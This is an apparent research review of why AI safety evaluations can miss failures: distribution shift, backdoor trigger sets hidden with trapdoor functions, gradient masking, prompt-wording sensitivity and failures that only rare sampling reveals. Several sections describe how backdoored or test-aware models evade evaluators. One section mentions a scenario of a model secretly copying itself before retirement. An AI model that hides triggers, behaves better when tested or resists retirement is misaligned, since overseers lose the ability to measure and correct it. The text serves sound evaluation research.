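A failure-free evaluation puts no limit on the failure rate in deployment unless something links the mix of inputs in testing to the mix in deployment. Kaur proves this with a single example, in which all the failures lie in a region of inputs that is very rare in testing and very common in deployment. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) makes the same point about abilities. A system that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions will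 probably do about as well on more questions from that set. Real tasks do not come from the set, so any prediction about them assumes that the questions are a good proxy.

Evaluators could connect test results to use without assuming smoothness. If they knew that no kind of input is more than 10 times as common in use as in testing, the failure rate in use could be at most 10 times the rate in testing, or 3% after 1,000 clean tests. But they would have to know this for every kind of input, including those nobody has thought of. In practice, they usually rely on smoothness instead.

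**The limit may not hold for a different mix of users.** Suppose 10 of the 1,000 failure-free tests were in Swahili. For someone who writes only in Swahili, those 10 tests give an upper limit of 26% on the failure rate. Evaluators who quote her the 0.3% limit from all 1,000 tests are assuming that the model is as reliable in Swahili as in the other languages. Zhao concludes that reliability claims should name the users they cover, and describes an earlier study in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. A user with 90% of questions like the first test and 10% like the second would see about 87% correct answers, and a user with the opposite mix would see about 59%.

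A narrower claim can be supported with fairly few tests. Zhao gives the example of a customer-support system that must be shown, with 95% confidence, to have a serious failure rate below 2.5% in billing disputes. That takes 119 conversations without a serious failure, provided they are a fair sample of the disputes its customers bring.

Users can word the same request in many ways, but a test often includes only one. Zhao warns that two prompts with the same meaning may have different risks of failure. To avoid relying on the smoothness assumption, evaluators would need to sample each wording in proportion to how often users choose it.

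Developers replace models, edit system prompts and adjust filters after testing. An evaluator who keeps citing the old result assumes that a small change to the system causes only a small change in its behaviour.

**Longer or more active use.** Yu and colleagues found that 143 of their 210 benchmarks test single exchanges. Applying those results to long conversations, or to agents that act on their own, is a much bigger extrapolation.

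### From a questionnaire to an agent

In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) examine that step for one popular kind of test. The tester briefly describes a situation to a language model and asks what it would do, or which action is right. One item casts the model as a babysitter who can either expose the child to something potentially lethal or keep the child safe and entertained. Developers then deploy the same model as an agent inside a scaffold, software that gives it information and tools and carries out its commands.

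A model that passes 1,000 randomly drawn items has a failure rate below about 0.3% on items of that kind. For this bound to apply to the agent, the model's answers have to match what it does inside a scaffold, and its behaviour has to carry over from one real situation to another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concentrate on the scaffold, which they argue simultaneously changes the model's inputs, its available actions, the length of the interaction and how the model processes information.

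Their own example shows how much a questionnaire differs from the situation an agent would face. In the questionnaire, the model learns that its developer will retire it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and then has to say whether it will. An agent in the same position would read about a new model in a cheerful company email, surrounded by lunch plans and a fire safety policy, and nobody would point out that it could copy itself or ask whether it will.

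In kernel terms, the correlations left by changes along separate dimensions multiply. If each of the four changes alone left a correlation of 0.8 between the questionnaire and the agent, all four together would leave 0.41. Even a perfectly precise questionnaire result would then reduce the standard deviation for the agent only from 1 to 0.91. The 0.8 is invented, and nobody has measured the real correlations, but the example shows how four modest differences can make a test nearly uninformative.

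The most direct evidence Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite comes from Andriushchenko and colleagues. Models that usually refused harmful requests in a chat often carried them out as agents, even without a jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat safety training). Other researchers found similar results for agents that operate a web browser.

Some of the other evidence is less relevant. One scaffold raised a model's success at a number puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%, but this is a change in the model's ability rather than its inclinations. Another result suggests that agents could even be safer than the questionnaires indicate, because scaffolds often encourage reasoning, and models that learned to reason about written safety rules before answering became better at resisting harmful requests. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary and the question open. They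 make a good case that evaluators need a reason to apply questionnaire results to agents, but a weaker case that those results are always too favourable.

### Triggers that tests rarely hit

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) shows how wrong an evaluator can be about a model with a trigger set if the link between testing and use fails. Let ε be the probability that a test input falls in the trigger set, δ the probability that a deployment input does, and L the difference in average harm between trigger inputs and all others, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model's risk in deployment differs by at least δL from that of a safe model that behaves identically outside the trigger set, but a tester can tell the two apart only if at least one test input falls in the set.

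All m random tests miss the trigger set with probability (1 − ε)^m. Srivastava proves that any method of estimating deployment risk from such tests must, for at least one of the two models, have an average error of at least

(δL / 4)(1 − ε)^m.

If ε = 0.0001, δ = 0.2, L = 1 and m = 1,000, the tests all miss with a probability of about 90%, and the published proof shows that the error is at least 0.05 × 0.905, or about 0.045. A direct argument doubles this bound. When the tests all miss, the tester sees the same results as she would from the safe model. If the safe model's risk is 0 and the unsafe model's is 0.2, any number she reports is at least 0.1 away from one of them, so the error is at least 0.1 × 0.905, or about 0.09. The published proof gives half that because one of its steps is cruder.

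The zero-failure bound still holds in this example because the model fails on 0.01% of test inputs, which is below the limit of 0.3%. The model fails on 20% of inputs in use, 2,000 times as often.

On average, a tester finds the first trigger after 1/ε tests, here 10,000. Finding at least one with probability 1 − η takes about ln(1/η)/ε tests, or about 30,000 for 95%. This is the 3/n formula solved for n. It assumes that every trigger input produces a visible failure. If only half of the runs on trigger inputs do, the tester needs about twice as many tests.

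Srivastava gives two everyday examples. One is a chatbot that was tested on few toxic messages but has some users who write little else. The other is a self-driving car that was tested in hardly any snow but belongs to a customer who uses it only in snow. Evaluators who think of snow can test in it, but the theorem applies to passive testers, who keep sampling from a fixed evaluation distribution. Its lower bound is large only if that distribution seriously under-represents what users do.

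Srivastava also states that the results concern worst-case models and do not imply that typical trained models have hidden triggers. The comparison holds only if the model behaves exactly like a safe model outside the trigger set. A real model might behave slightly oddly near its triggers. Smoothness would then help a tester, who could follow up the odd answers.

### What changes when testers adapt or look inside

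For testers who choose each query in light of earlier answers, Srivastava proves a lower bound of (εL/4)(1 − mε). With the numbers above, it is about 0.00002, some 2,000 times smaller than the passive bound. The proof places the trigger set at random among all inputs, so that no query is more likely to land in it than any other. But then only a fraction ε of deployment inputs falls in it on average, which keeps the risk, and therefore the bound, small.

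Srivastava uses cryptography to hide a large risk from adaptive testers. A trapdoor one-way function is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key. Each input consists of two strings, and the model misbehaves when applying the function to the second string gives the first. A tester without the key has almost no chance of producing such a pair, while a deployment environment with the key can make every input a trigger.

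Cryptographers widely assume that such functions exist, but nobody has proved it. The construction also fails if the tester can compute the function, because she can then build triggers herself. It models a deliberate backdoor well if the backdoor's owner controls the inputs in deployment, but it gives little reason to expect ordinary training to produce anything so well hidden.

Kaur gives adaptive testing more credit. Suppose a team of attackers breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If one of their campaigns fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A passive benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to lower the odds as much, if the harm occurs once in 1,000 prompts in an unsafe model and half as often in a safe one. But evaluators have to estimate the 90% by trying the attack on a reference model with a known fault, then assume that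 an unknown fault in the new model is about as easy to find.

**Looking inside the model.** Srivastava's last theorem gives evaluators a probe that reads the model's internal activity and guesses whether a trigger is active. Its quality γ is the share of triggers it catches plus the share of other inputs it correctly passes, minus 1, so a coin flip scores 0 and a perfect probe 1. According to the theorem, an estimate of deployment risk within ε_R of the truth, with a probability of error of at most η, needs no more than

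18 / (γ² ε_R²) · ln(12/η)

samples from deployment, and as many from the evaluation distribution. For a probe that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of input (γ = 0.8), an error of 0.05 and 95% confidence, that is about 62,000 of each. If the probe is right only 60% of the time, the number is about a million.

The formula doesn't depend on how rare triggers are in testing, but it does require real inputs from deployment and knowledge of how often the probe catches triggers, which is hard to get without examples of them. The correction for the probe's errors also contains a mistake. If triggers make up 20% of inputs, always cause a failure and are the only inputs that do, the risk is 0.20, but the published formulas give 0.11 for the 90% probe, however many samples evaluators collect. Better algebra would fix this. But evaluators who had a fair sample of deployment inputs and could score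 the model's answers wouldn't need the probe, because averaging about 740 scores would be accurate enough. A probe helps mainly when evaluators can't recognise the harm from the output.

### Why the tested region may be calmer than the rest

These theorems do not settle whether real models behave more evenly on the tested inputs than elsewhere, which would make evaluations too reassuring. Training, repairs and the choice of tests could each cause this difference.

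The evidence is best for training. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young point out that developers shape a model's behaviour largely by comparing pairs of short answers to short prompts, and most safety benchmarks also consist of short prompts. So testers measure the model where training has affected it most. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite an experiment in which MacDiarmid and colleagues applied standard training with human feedback to a misaligned model, which then behaved well in chat evaluations but not in agentic tasks. This is one preliminary result, but the pattern would mislead an evaluator who relied on chat evaluations.

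SafeOpt's cautious search for drone settings is less prone to this error because it looks for a region where behaviour varies little, without changing the drone. Training an AI reduces variation in the region where evaluators will later measure it, and may change little elsewhere.

Repairing the failures an evaluation finds creates a separate problem. Suppose a model fails 10 of 1,000 prompts, and its developer trains it until those 10 pass, then reruns the same 1,000. The clean result no longer supports the 0.3% limit, because the developer has fitted the model to the prompts. If the training fixed only those 10 prompts, the model still fails on about 1% of new ones, and a fresh sample of 1,000 would almost certainly include a failure. If the training also fixed similar prompts, the true failure rate may be far lower. The developer can tell which happened only by testing the model on new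 prompts.

Software engineers have long distinguished testing that looks for faults from testing that estimates how often users will encounter them. Zhao recalls a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 of those lowers the failure rate by 0.02 a year, while fixing a single fault that appears every five years lowers it by 0.2. A long list of repairs is therefore poor evidence of reliability. Tests that resemble ordinary use tend to find the most common faults first, and repairing those removes the most risk, although the old test results are then no longer good evidence of the software's reliability.

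The evidence that repairs to language models are narrow is indirect. Kaur cites attacks that got past refusals by putting a request in the past tense or in another language, and also reports that familiar and new attacks succeed at different rates once models do well on a benchmark. Narrow repairs would produce both results, but neither result isolates the effect of repairs from that of the original training. SafeOpt would have an equivalent problem only if an engineer adjusted the drone after every crash and then flew only the same routes again.

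A tester who stays near ordinary use would be the closest match to a cautious agent that visits only safe states. Such a tester may avoid strange inputs only because they are hard to think of or laborious to set up. A model that recognises tests and behaves better during them could show few problems even when the tester does try strange inputs.

There is good evidence that testers cover a narrow region. In the review by Yu and colleagues, 170 of the 210 benchmarks look only for known risks with predetermined triggers, and 186 use a fixed dataset. But the region isn't always near ordinary use. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, with 9,089 real user queries. On a scale where identical texts score 1, the benchmark prompts averaged about 0.18 in similarity to one another and only about 0.06 to the real queries.

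These benchmarks were designed to find failures, which a cautious agent never tries to do, but they cover only one small area. If developers have trained a model heavily to refuse requests like those in the benchmarks, it may behave very consistently on them and much less so when a harmful request looks ordinary. Kaur's comparison can't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks, because Kaur knows of no large public collection of such attacks.

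## Experiments on how sharply model behaviour changes with the input

Researchers have directly measured how fast a neural network's output changes with its input. Their oldest dispute over these measurements is about image classifiers and closely resembles the problem of fitting a length scale to calm data.

### Estimating the steepest slope from samples

An image classifier gives every possible label a score and picks the highest-scoring label. Attackers can often make it pick a wrong label by changing the image so slightly that people don't notice. Researchers used to measure robustness by the smallest change with which an attack succeeded, but a better attack might succeed with a smaller one. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) therefore proposed CLEVER, a robustness score that doesn't depend on any attack.

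Let g be the model's score for the right label minus its score for a rival. If g can fall by at most L per unit of distance, no change to the image smaller than g/L can raise the rival's score above the right label's. Here L is a local Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope within a fixed distance of the image. For the largest images that neighbourhood has 150,528 dimensions, far too many to search, so CLEVER samples it. It computes the gradient at 1,024 random points near the image, keeps the steepest, and repeats this 500 times, for 512,000 gradients in all. It then fits an extreme value distribution with a finite upper end to the 500 maxima and uses that end as its estimate of L, which can therefore be somewhat higher than the steepest slope in the sample.

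For nearly every image, a standard statistical test found no conflict between the maxima and the fitted curve. Successful attacks are a stricter check, because a score larger than the change that fooled the classifier must be wrong. The score exceeded that change on at most 4% of the images for two of the three largest networks, and on up to 25% for the third, Inception-v3, though mostly by a small amount.

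Weng and colleagues also tried an older method, which estimates L from the slopes between pairs of sampled points. On a small network, attacks succeeded with an average change of 0.37. CLEVER gave an average safe distance of 0.15, while the older method gave 2.50, nearly seven times the average change that attacks needed. A line between two random points seldom runs in a function's steepest direction, especially in thousands of dimensions. Testing language models by comparing answers to pairs of prompts is closer to the older method than to CLEVER, because testers usually see outputs but not gradients.

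Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that an estimate of a bound is not a bound, and constructed a counterexample. It starts with a classifier that small changes can fool and adds a first step that rounds every pixel to one of 256 levels. Ordinary image files already have only 256 levels, so the classifier works as before and is just as easy to fool. But its output is now flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps in between. Random points almost surely land on the flat parts, where the gradient is zero, so CLEVER estimates an L of zero and returns its highest possible score.

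CLEVER is meant only for functions with finite slopes, and a staircase's slope is infinite at each jump. Goodfellow met this condition by replacing each jump with a short, steep ramp. If there is a single input and the ramps take up one ten-millionth of its range, the slope on a ramp is ten million times the average slope, yet there is a 95% chance that all 512,000 samples miss the ramps. Rounding errors inside a computer can unintentionally flatten gradients in a similar way, which researchers call gradient masking, and CLEVER does not detect when this happens.

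If 512,000 randomly sampled gradients are all small, the zero-failure bound from random testing implies, with 95% confidence, that the gradient is large in less than about 6 millionths of the neighbourhood. This limits how often random noise lands where the gradient is large, but it doesn't provide the limit on gradient size that CLEVER needs.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that CLEVER is a tool for a network's designers, who know how an image is processed before it reaches the classifier. Because rounding hardly changes an image, a designer can run the rounded image through the network but ignore the rounding when computing gradients. They tested this on a 121-layer network with 100 images and two kinds of masking, coarse rounding and image compression. The average score against a randomly chosen wrong label was 0.36 without masking, 0.26 with rounding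 and 0.28 with compression, so masking no longer raised the score.

The reply deals with the staircase only because the evaluator knows it is there. Goodfellow had already conceded that a user who knows about the masking might get reasonable estimates. The reply does not resolve the silent failures, which are the ones that matter for the comparison with AI evaluation, because nobody has a list of the places where training flattened a model's behaviour.

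*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) reviews methods for estimating a network's Lipschitz constant, which still require a choice between guarantees and scale. Computing the constant exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently for large networks in general. Multiplying together a limit for each layer takes little compute and gives a true upper bound, but often a very loose one. Sampling methods such as CLEVER work on large networks and often come close to the true value, but without a formal guarantee.

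For a simple function, sampling can come very close to the maximum slope. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that softmax, the step that turns a network's scores into probabilities, has a Lipschitz constant (maximum slope) of 1/2. The largest slopes sampled inside two language models were 0.4999 for GPT-2 and 0.4995 for Qwen3, though without the proof these samples could not rule out a steeper slope.

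### Random changes and worst-case changes

Plainly visible random noise often leaves a classifier's label unchanged, even when a tiny, well-chosen change to the image would alter it. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) explain why in *Robustness of classifiers*. If the boundary between two labels is nearly flat close to an image, and its nearest point is at distance r, a change aimed straight at the boundary needs length r. A random change spreads its length over all d dimensions, so only about 1/√d of it points at the boundary, and it has to be about √d times as long to cross. For their largest images, √d is almost 400, and random noise of length 100r would cross a perfectly flat boundary only about once in 19,000 tries.

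The theory was tested on four networks by looking for the smallest successful change within a random subset of directions. It predicts that an attacker limited to 1% of the dimensions needs a change 10 times as long as the smallest one that works when all directions are allowed. The measured averages were within 10% of this prediction for every network. An attacker with little control therefore still does far better than chance, and a change of this size may still be too faint to see.

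Random noise can understate a model's sensitivity even when there is no hidden region of rough behaviour. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gives the example of a linear classifier with 2,500 dimensions, which random noise fools only when it is at least 15 times as long as the worst-case change. A linear function has the same slope everywhere, so a single gradient would fully reveal its sensitivity. Testers who rely on random noise underestimate that sensitivity because of the directions they try, whereas those who fit a length scale in a calm region do so because of where they measure.

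The shape of the failure regions also matters. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026) analyses random noise as a defence for image classifiers. The defence works if the failures lie in thin filaments, because a small random change moves an attacker's image out of them, but it fails if they fill large balls, because the changed image stays inside. Thin filaments are harder for testers, since random samples can easily miss them but will hit a large enough ball.

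For text, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller gap between the effects of random and deliberately chosen changes. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, they took 300 passages and replaced about 5% of the tokens, the words or word fragments that a language model reads. At the same positions, they used either random tokens or tokens chosen using gradients to confuse the model. Across six small models, the random replacements altered about 18% of the text that the model then generated, and the chosen ones altered 24–26%. When they replaced up to 30% of the tokens, the figures were 57–58% and 61–64%.

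These numbers don't contradict the factor of 400. Chan and colleagues compared the damage from a fixed number of edits, whereas Fawzi and colleagues compared how large a change was needed to cause a fixed amount of damage. The attack did not optimise which positions to edit, and a random token in the middle of a sentence is already a drastic change. The models were four versions of GPT-2, from 2019, and two small Qwen2.5 models, so the results are weak evidence about current chatbots.

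### Harmless changes to a prompt

Most users aren't looking for the worst possible wording, and measurements of how much ordinary rewording matters range from almost nothing to almost everything.

The largest differences come from older models. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) summarises work that found accuracy gaps of up to 76 percentage points between formats that differ only in details such as spacing, capitals and separators. For Llama-2-70B-chat, the gap between the best and worst prompt was 45 points. The paper also covers results from Mizrahi and colleagues, who tested 20 models on 39 tasks with over 6.5 million items and found that rewording changed which models scored highest. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), the accuracy of GPT-2 small changed by 85 points when the experimenters swapped one object phrase for another.

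Figures like these are maxima, which grow with the number of models and formats that researchers try. At the other extreme, *KairosAgent* (2026) reports that rewording a forecasting agent's instructions for using tools changed its accuracy by +0.17, −1.95 and +1.71 points in three domains. *AlienBench* (2026), a test of how novel a model's ideas are, falls in between. It ranked the same models under six wordings of the prompt. The rank correlations for the 15 pairs of wordings were between 0.58 and 0.97, with a median of 0.75.

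Large models are still sensitive to phrasing. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) covers four open-weight models with 70 to 120 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions in English and Spanish. When the researchers scored each answer option by its best paraphrase instead of its original wording, the gap between the English and Spanish scores narrowed, which means that part of the apparent gap in knowledge came from phrasing.

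*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) tested each request in five forms: a standard wording, a paraphrase, a translation, a mixture of languages and an indirect version. It counted the harmful requests that a model handled safely in the standard form but unsafely in at least one other. Its title comes close to the thesis that benign evaluations understate variation.

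That count mixes variation between inputs with variation between repeated runs on the same input. If a model fails 10% of the time on every prompt, whatever the wording, 34% of the prompts it passes once will still fail at least once in four more tries. The paper recommends reporting the instability between repeated runs separately, which would reveal this effect. Rewording also sometimes changes the request. An AI judged that the intent was preserved in 92–94% of the paraphrases, translations and mixtures, but in only 82% of the indirect versions.

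The same rewordings led models to refuse harmless requests about as often as to comply with harmful ones. This sensitivity to wording may therefore be a general property of the models rather than a weakness specific to their safety training.

*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) separates how well a model tells harmful requests from harmless ones from how readily it refuses. The experimenters varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's message, for 13 models. The ability to tell requests apart differed greatly between models but only slightly between types of prompt. Averages for the prompt types that differed most clearly ranged from 2.25 to 2.46 standard deviations. Switching from prompts that encouraged answers to prompts that encouraged refusals changed readiness to refuse in the same direction in all 13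 models.

A shift in a model's readiness to comply can change its behaviour considerably, even if it distinguishes harmful from harmless requests as well as before. If the two kinds of request are separated by 2.4 standard deviations and the threshold is neutral, the model complies with about 12% of harmful requests. If the threshold then moves towards compliance by half a standard deviation (a figure invented for illustration), the model complies with 24%.

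Some of the measured variation comes from the judge, which in safety benchmarks is often a language model. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reports that rewording the judge's instructions without changing their meaning shifted the share of outputs classified as harmful by 10.8 percentage points on average and by more than 20 in the most extreme case. An evaluator who sees a model's failure rate jump between two test suites should therefore check the judge before attributing the jump to the model.

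None of these results concerns context length, which may matter more than wording for an agent that works through long documents. The results support only part of the comparison with a fitted length scale. A test with a single wording understates how much behaviour varies, but testers can measure the variation by rewording ordinary prompts. Rewording also changes behaviour in both directions, so a typical wording may give about the right average failure rate even when the worst wording is far worse, whereas a safety margin fitted to calm data has no similar protection against error.

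### A map of where models fail

In *Manifold of Failure*, Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) searched for model failures and mapped where they occur. A language model scored each prompt from 0 to 1 on how indirectly it makes its request and on how much authority its writer claims. These two scores are the prompt's coordinates on the map, which is divided into a 25 by 25 grid of 625 cells.

The search started from 100 prompts and ran for 15,000 steps. At each step it altered a stored prompt, gave the new version to the model under test and had two other models judge the response for ten kinds of harm. Each cell kept only the prompt with the worst score so far. Munshi and colleagues use the term "basin" for a connected area with scores above 0.5.

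| Model | Cells filled, of 625 | Filled cells above 0.5 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 394 | 370 (94%) | 0.93 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 227 | 146 (64%) | 0.73 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 452 | 0 | 0.47 |

On Llama-3-8B's map, failures form one large plateau with a few narrow safe channels at particular levels of claimed authority. GPT-OSS-20B's map has scattered patches of failure with safe cells among them, so a small move can change the score from high to low. GPT-5-Mini's map is nearly flat.

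Munshi and colleagues assume that the space of behaviour is continuous and has few dimensions, and describe the model's behaviour as a smooth function on it. Their maps fit that description unevenly. Scores change abruptly at certain levels of authority in all three models, and they call GPT-OSS-20B's failure landscape rough and fragmented. A tester who used Llama-3-8B to estimate how far a result generalises to other inputs would be badly wrong about GPT-OSS-20B.

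The method may also make the maps look more orderly than the behaviour is. Each cell keeps only its worst prompt, so a cell with one failure among many safe prompts looks the same as a cell full of failures, and the maps don't show how common failures are. The search also generates new prompts from stored ones, so neighbouring cells may fail alike because their prompts are related. On GPT-OSS-20B, a different search method with the same budget filled 395 cells, of which 18% scored above 0.5, compared with 64% for the original method.

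GPT-5-Mini's flatness calls for the same caution, because its highest score is exactly 0.50 under every search method. The scoring appears to give half its weight to the judges' yes-or-no votes, so a response that neither judge calls unsafe could not score above 0.50. The result is still good evidence that 15,000 attempts found nothing the judges considered unsafe, but we can infer little from it about how smoothly the model's behaviour varies below that score.

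Munshi and colleagues also estimate a Lipschitz constant of 6.75 from Llama-3-8B's map and use it to derive a lower limit on the scores that remain after a filter rewrites the prompts. They report no violations for three filters. With their figures, however, the limit drops below zero, the lowest possible score, for any prompt more than about 0.006 from the safe region, which is a seventh of a cell's width if the distance is measured on the map. No result beyond that distance could have violated the limit, so the lack of violations is weak support for the theory.

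In a smaller follow-up with five other models, the cells in any two models' maps overlapped by 48–69%. The shared search method probably explains some of this overlap, but an evaluator could perhaps use known failures in older models to decide where to test a new one.

### Models trained with a trigger

Researchers have deliberately trained language models to behave normally unless the input contains a particular marker. Training can therefore produce a trigger set like the one in Srivastava's theorems, and normal behaviour on inputs outside this set may provide no information about it.

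Staying close to the tested inputs doesn't help either. If the marker is one extra word, every prompt in the test set is one edit away from the trigger set, but a tester who adds random words from a vocabulary of 50,000 will hit the marker only once in 50,000 tries on average. If the marker is a specific three-word sequence, that falls to once in 125 trillion. Goodfellow's ramps have much the same structure, with steep regions close to every sample but almost no chance that a sample lands in one.

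Models with planted triggers are counterexamples to the general claim that normal behaviour on enough ordinary prompts must reveal whatever else a model does. They don't show how often ordinary training produces such triggers, and even a planted trigger may leave traces in the answers to nearby prompts.

### Text has no agreed distance

All the work on images depends on a measure of distance, and the choice of measure affects the results. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style treatment of deep learning theory, makes the measure part of the definition of robustness and says that the usual ones match human perception imperfectly. One common measure is the largest change to any pixel, and another adds up the changes to all of them. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports a test of ten image classifiers with the largest-change measure alone and then with several measures. Compared with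 the first test, robustness was 12.3 percentage points lower on average across the measures, and 23.5 points lower when each model was scored on its worst measure.

The difference between two images can be measured by subtracting their pixel values. Text has several possible measures, but each has its own flaw. Counting edits treats "do" and "do not" as close, although they have opposite meanings. Counting changed characters can miss a change in what the model reads, because the same string can be split into tokens in more than one way. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the accuracy of a Llama model with about a billion parameters fell by 29.8% when text with identical characters was split into tokens in unusual ways.

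Features that people can name don't obviously predict model behaviour better. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), researchers coded 50 prompts for LLM judges on six features, including length, syntax and choice of verb, to try to explain why some wordings produce more agreement between models than others. None of the features predicted agreement better than a random grouping of the prompts would.

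Researchers usually measure the distance between texts with an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes for each text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Munshi and colleagues use one alongside their two-coordinate map, and state that their claims about smoothness refer to those spaces and not to edits of the text. This qualification is correct, and it means that the claims are partly about the embedding. Suppose a model refuses one prompt, scored 0, and complies with another, scored 1. If the prompts are 0.05 apart in one embedding and 0.8 apart in a second, the slope of the same behaviour is at least 20 in the first but may be as low as 1.25 in the second.

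Embeddings differ in which prompts they place close together, so an evaluator who could choose any embedding could always make a model look smooth. In the extreme case, she could use the model's own failure rate as the coordinate. Behaviour would then vary perfectly smoothly with position, but she couldn't place a new prompt without running it, so the smoothness would predict nothing. Similarly, an embedding that put every trigger prompt in a distant corner would make a model with a trigger look smooth, but only someone who already knew the trigger could build it. Changing only the units of an embedding would be harmless, since a refitted length scale would change with them.

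A useful embedding must therefore be fixed before the tests, and distances in it must predict differences in behaviour on prompts that nobody has run yet. Researchers can check these predictions by fitting Gaussian processes over prompt embeddings.

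## Studies that predict untested behaviour from tested behaviour

Several groups have used a model's results on some outputs or prompts to predict its results on others, then tested those predictions. Most tested them on new inputs of the same kind as the original ones, but the comparison with a length scale fitted to calm data mainly concerns inputs of a different kind.

### Failures that a few outputs miss

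Testers often run each prompt only once or a few times. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, measured how many failing prompts this misses. They took 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark organised by the risks named in regulations and company policies, and ran each one five times on two small open-weight models. In a separate run they collected 150 outputs per prompt. They call a prompt a hidden failure if none of its first five outputs was unsafe but at least one of the 150 was.

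| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of outputs that were unsafe, 5 per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Share of outputs that were unsafe, 150 per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with an unsafe output, 5 per prompt | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with an unsafe output, 150 per prompt | 1,554 | 290 |
| Prompts with no failure in the first 5 | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Hidden failures among them | 790 (16.0%) | 214 (3.8%) |

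The overall rate barely changed, but the number of prompts known to fail doubled for Qwen and more than tripled for Gemma. If 100 prompts each have a 1% chance of producing an unsafe output, running each one five times gives 500 outputs and about five failures, which matches the true rate. But those failures come from only about five prompts, because each prompt has a 95% chance of producing no failures in five runs (0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95). After 150 runs of each, about 78 of the 100 prompts will have failed at least once.

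A shallow test can measure the average failure rate well but be a poor guide to which prompts can fail. The average matters most for someone who asks once, while someone who can keep retrying a harmful request cares whether it ever works.

Hidden failures of this kind come from variation between runs of the same prompt, and they would appear even if every prompt had the same chance of failure. Broadwater and Broadwater's data show that this chance also differs a great deal between prompts. If every prompt had a 7.5% chance of failure on Qwen, practically all of them would have failed at least once in 150 runs, but 73% never did.

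In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled many more outputs per request. They gave five small safety-trained models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. For each request, they first generated one output by always choosing the most likely next token, then sampled 10,000 outputs at random. The share of requests with at least one harmful output rose from 1.6% to 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 1.6% to 63.9% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B.

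These counts are very sensitive to errors by the judge, which was a language model in both studies. If a judge wrongly flags one safe output in 10,000, then 10,000 safe outputs have a 63% chance of containing at least one "failure". Olmo's low figure suggests that random false alarms were rarer than this, because a fifth of that rate would account for the whole figure. Random errors therefore can't explain most of the result for Llama, unless Llama's refusals are harder to judge. Broadwater and Broadwater compared their judge with a human rater, one of the two authors, on 200 outputs and found 80% agreement.

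### Whether similar prompts fail together

Broadwater and Broadwater then asked which of the prompts with five clean outputs deserved more testing. All of these prompts had the same record, so any useful ranking had to use other information, such as the results of similar prompts.

One of Broadwater and Broadwater's rankings scores each prompt by how many of its 20 nearest prompts in an embedding failed in the first five runs, which is close to the simplest form of a smoothness assumption. Another uses the average similarity to the five nearest prompts that failed. They sorted the benchmark into groups of prompts with the same intent and drew neighbours only from other groups, so that a prompt's score would not depend on the results of its near-copies.

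For Qwen, 16.0% of the clean prompts were hidden failures. In the top-ranked tenth of prompts, the share was 37% with the first method and 39% with the second, or 2.3 and 2.4 times the base rate. A machine-learning model trained on the embedding and simple features of the text reached 2.5 times the base rate. Behaviour is therefore partly smooth across prompts, in that a failure is more likely near other failures.

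The evidence for Gemma is weaker. The two neighbour rankings found hidden failures at 1.8 and 1.7 times the base rate, but testing the longest prompts first gave 1.6 times. For Qwen, the longest prompts were slightly safer than average. But even for Qwen, the better neighbour ranking left about 600 of the 790 hidden failures outside the top tenth. A tester could use such a ranking to decide where to look next, but a low rank is not much evidence that a prompt is safe, as Broadwater and Broadwater warn.

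Angell and colleagues found that behaviour varied much less smoothly between similar prompts. They had another model, Grok-3, write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, then estimated the probability of a harmful answer to every version. Paraphrasing often changed the probability by several orders of magnitude. For a request asking for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Microsoft's Phi-4 had an estimated probability of about one in a million, but the worst paraphrase raised it to 19%, roughly 200,000 times higher. For Llama-3.1-8B, a different paraphrase of the same request raised the estimate from about one in 8 million to 28%.

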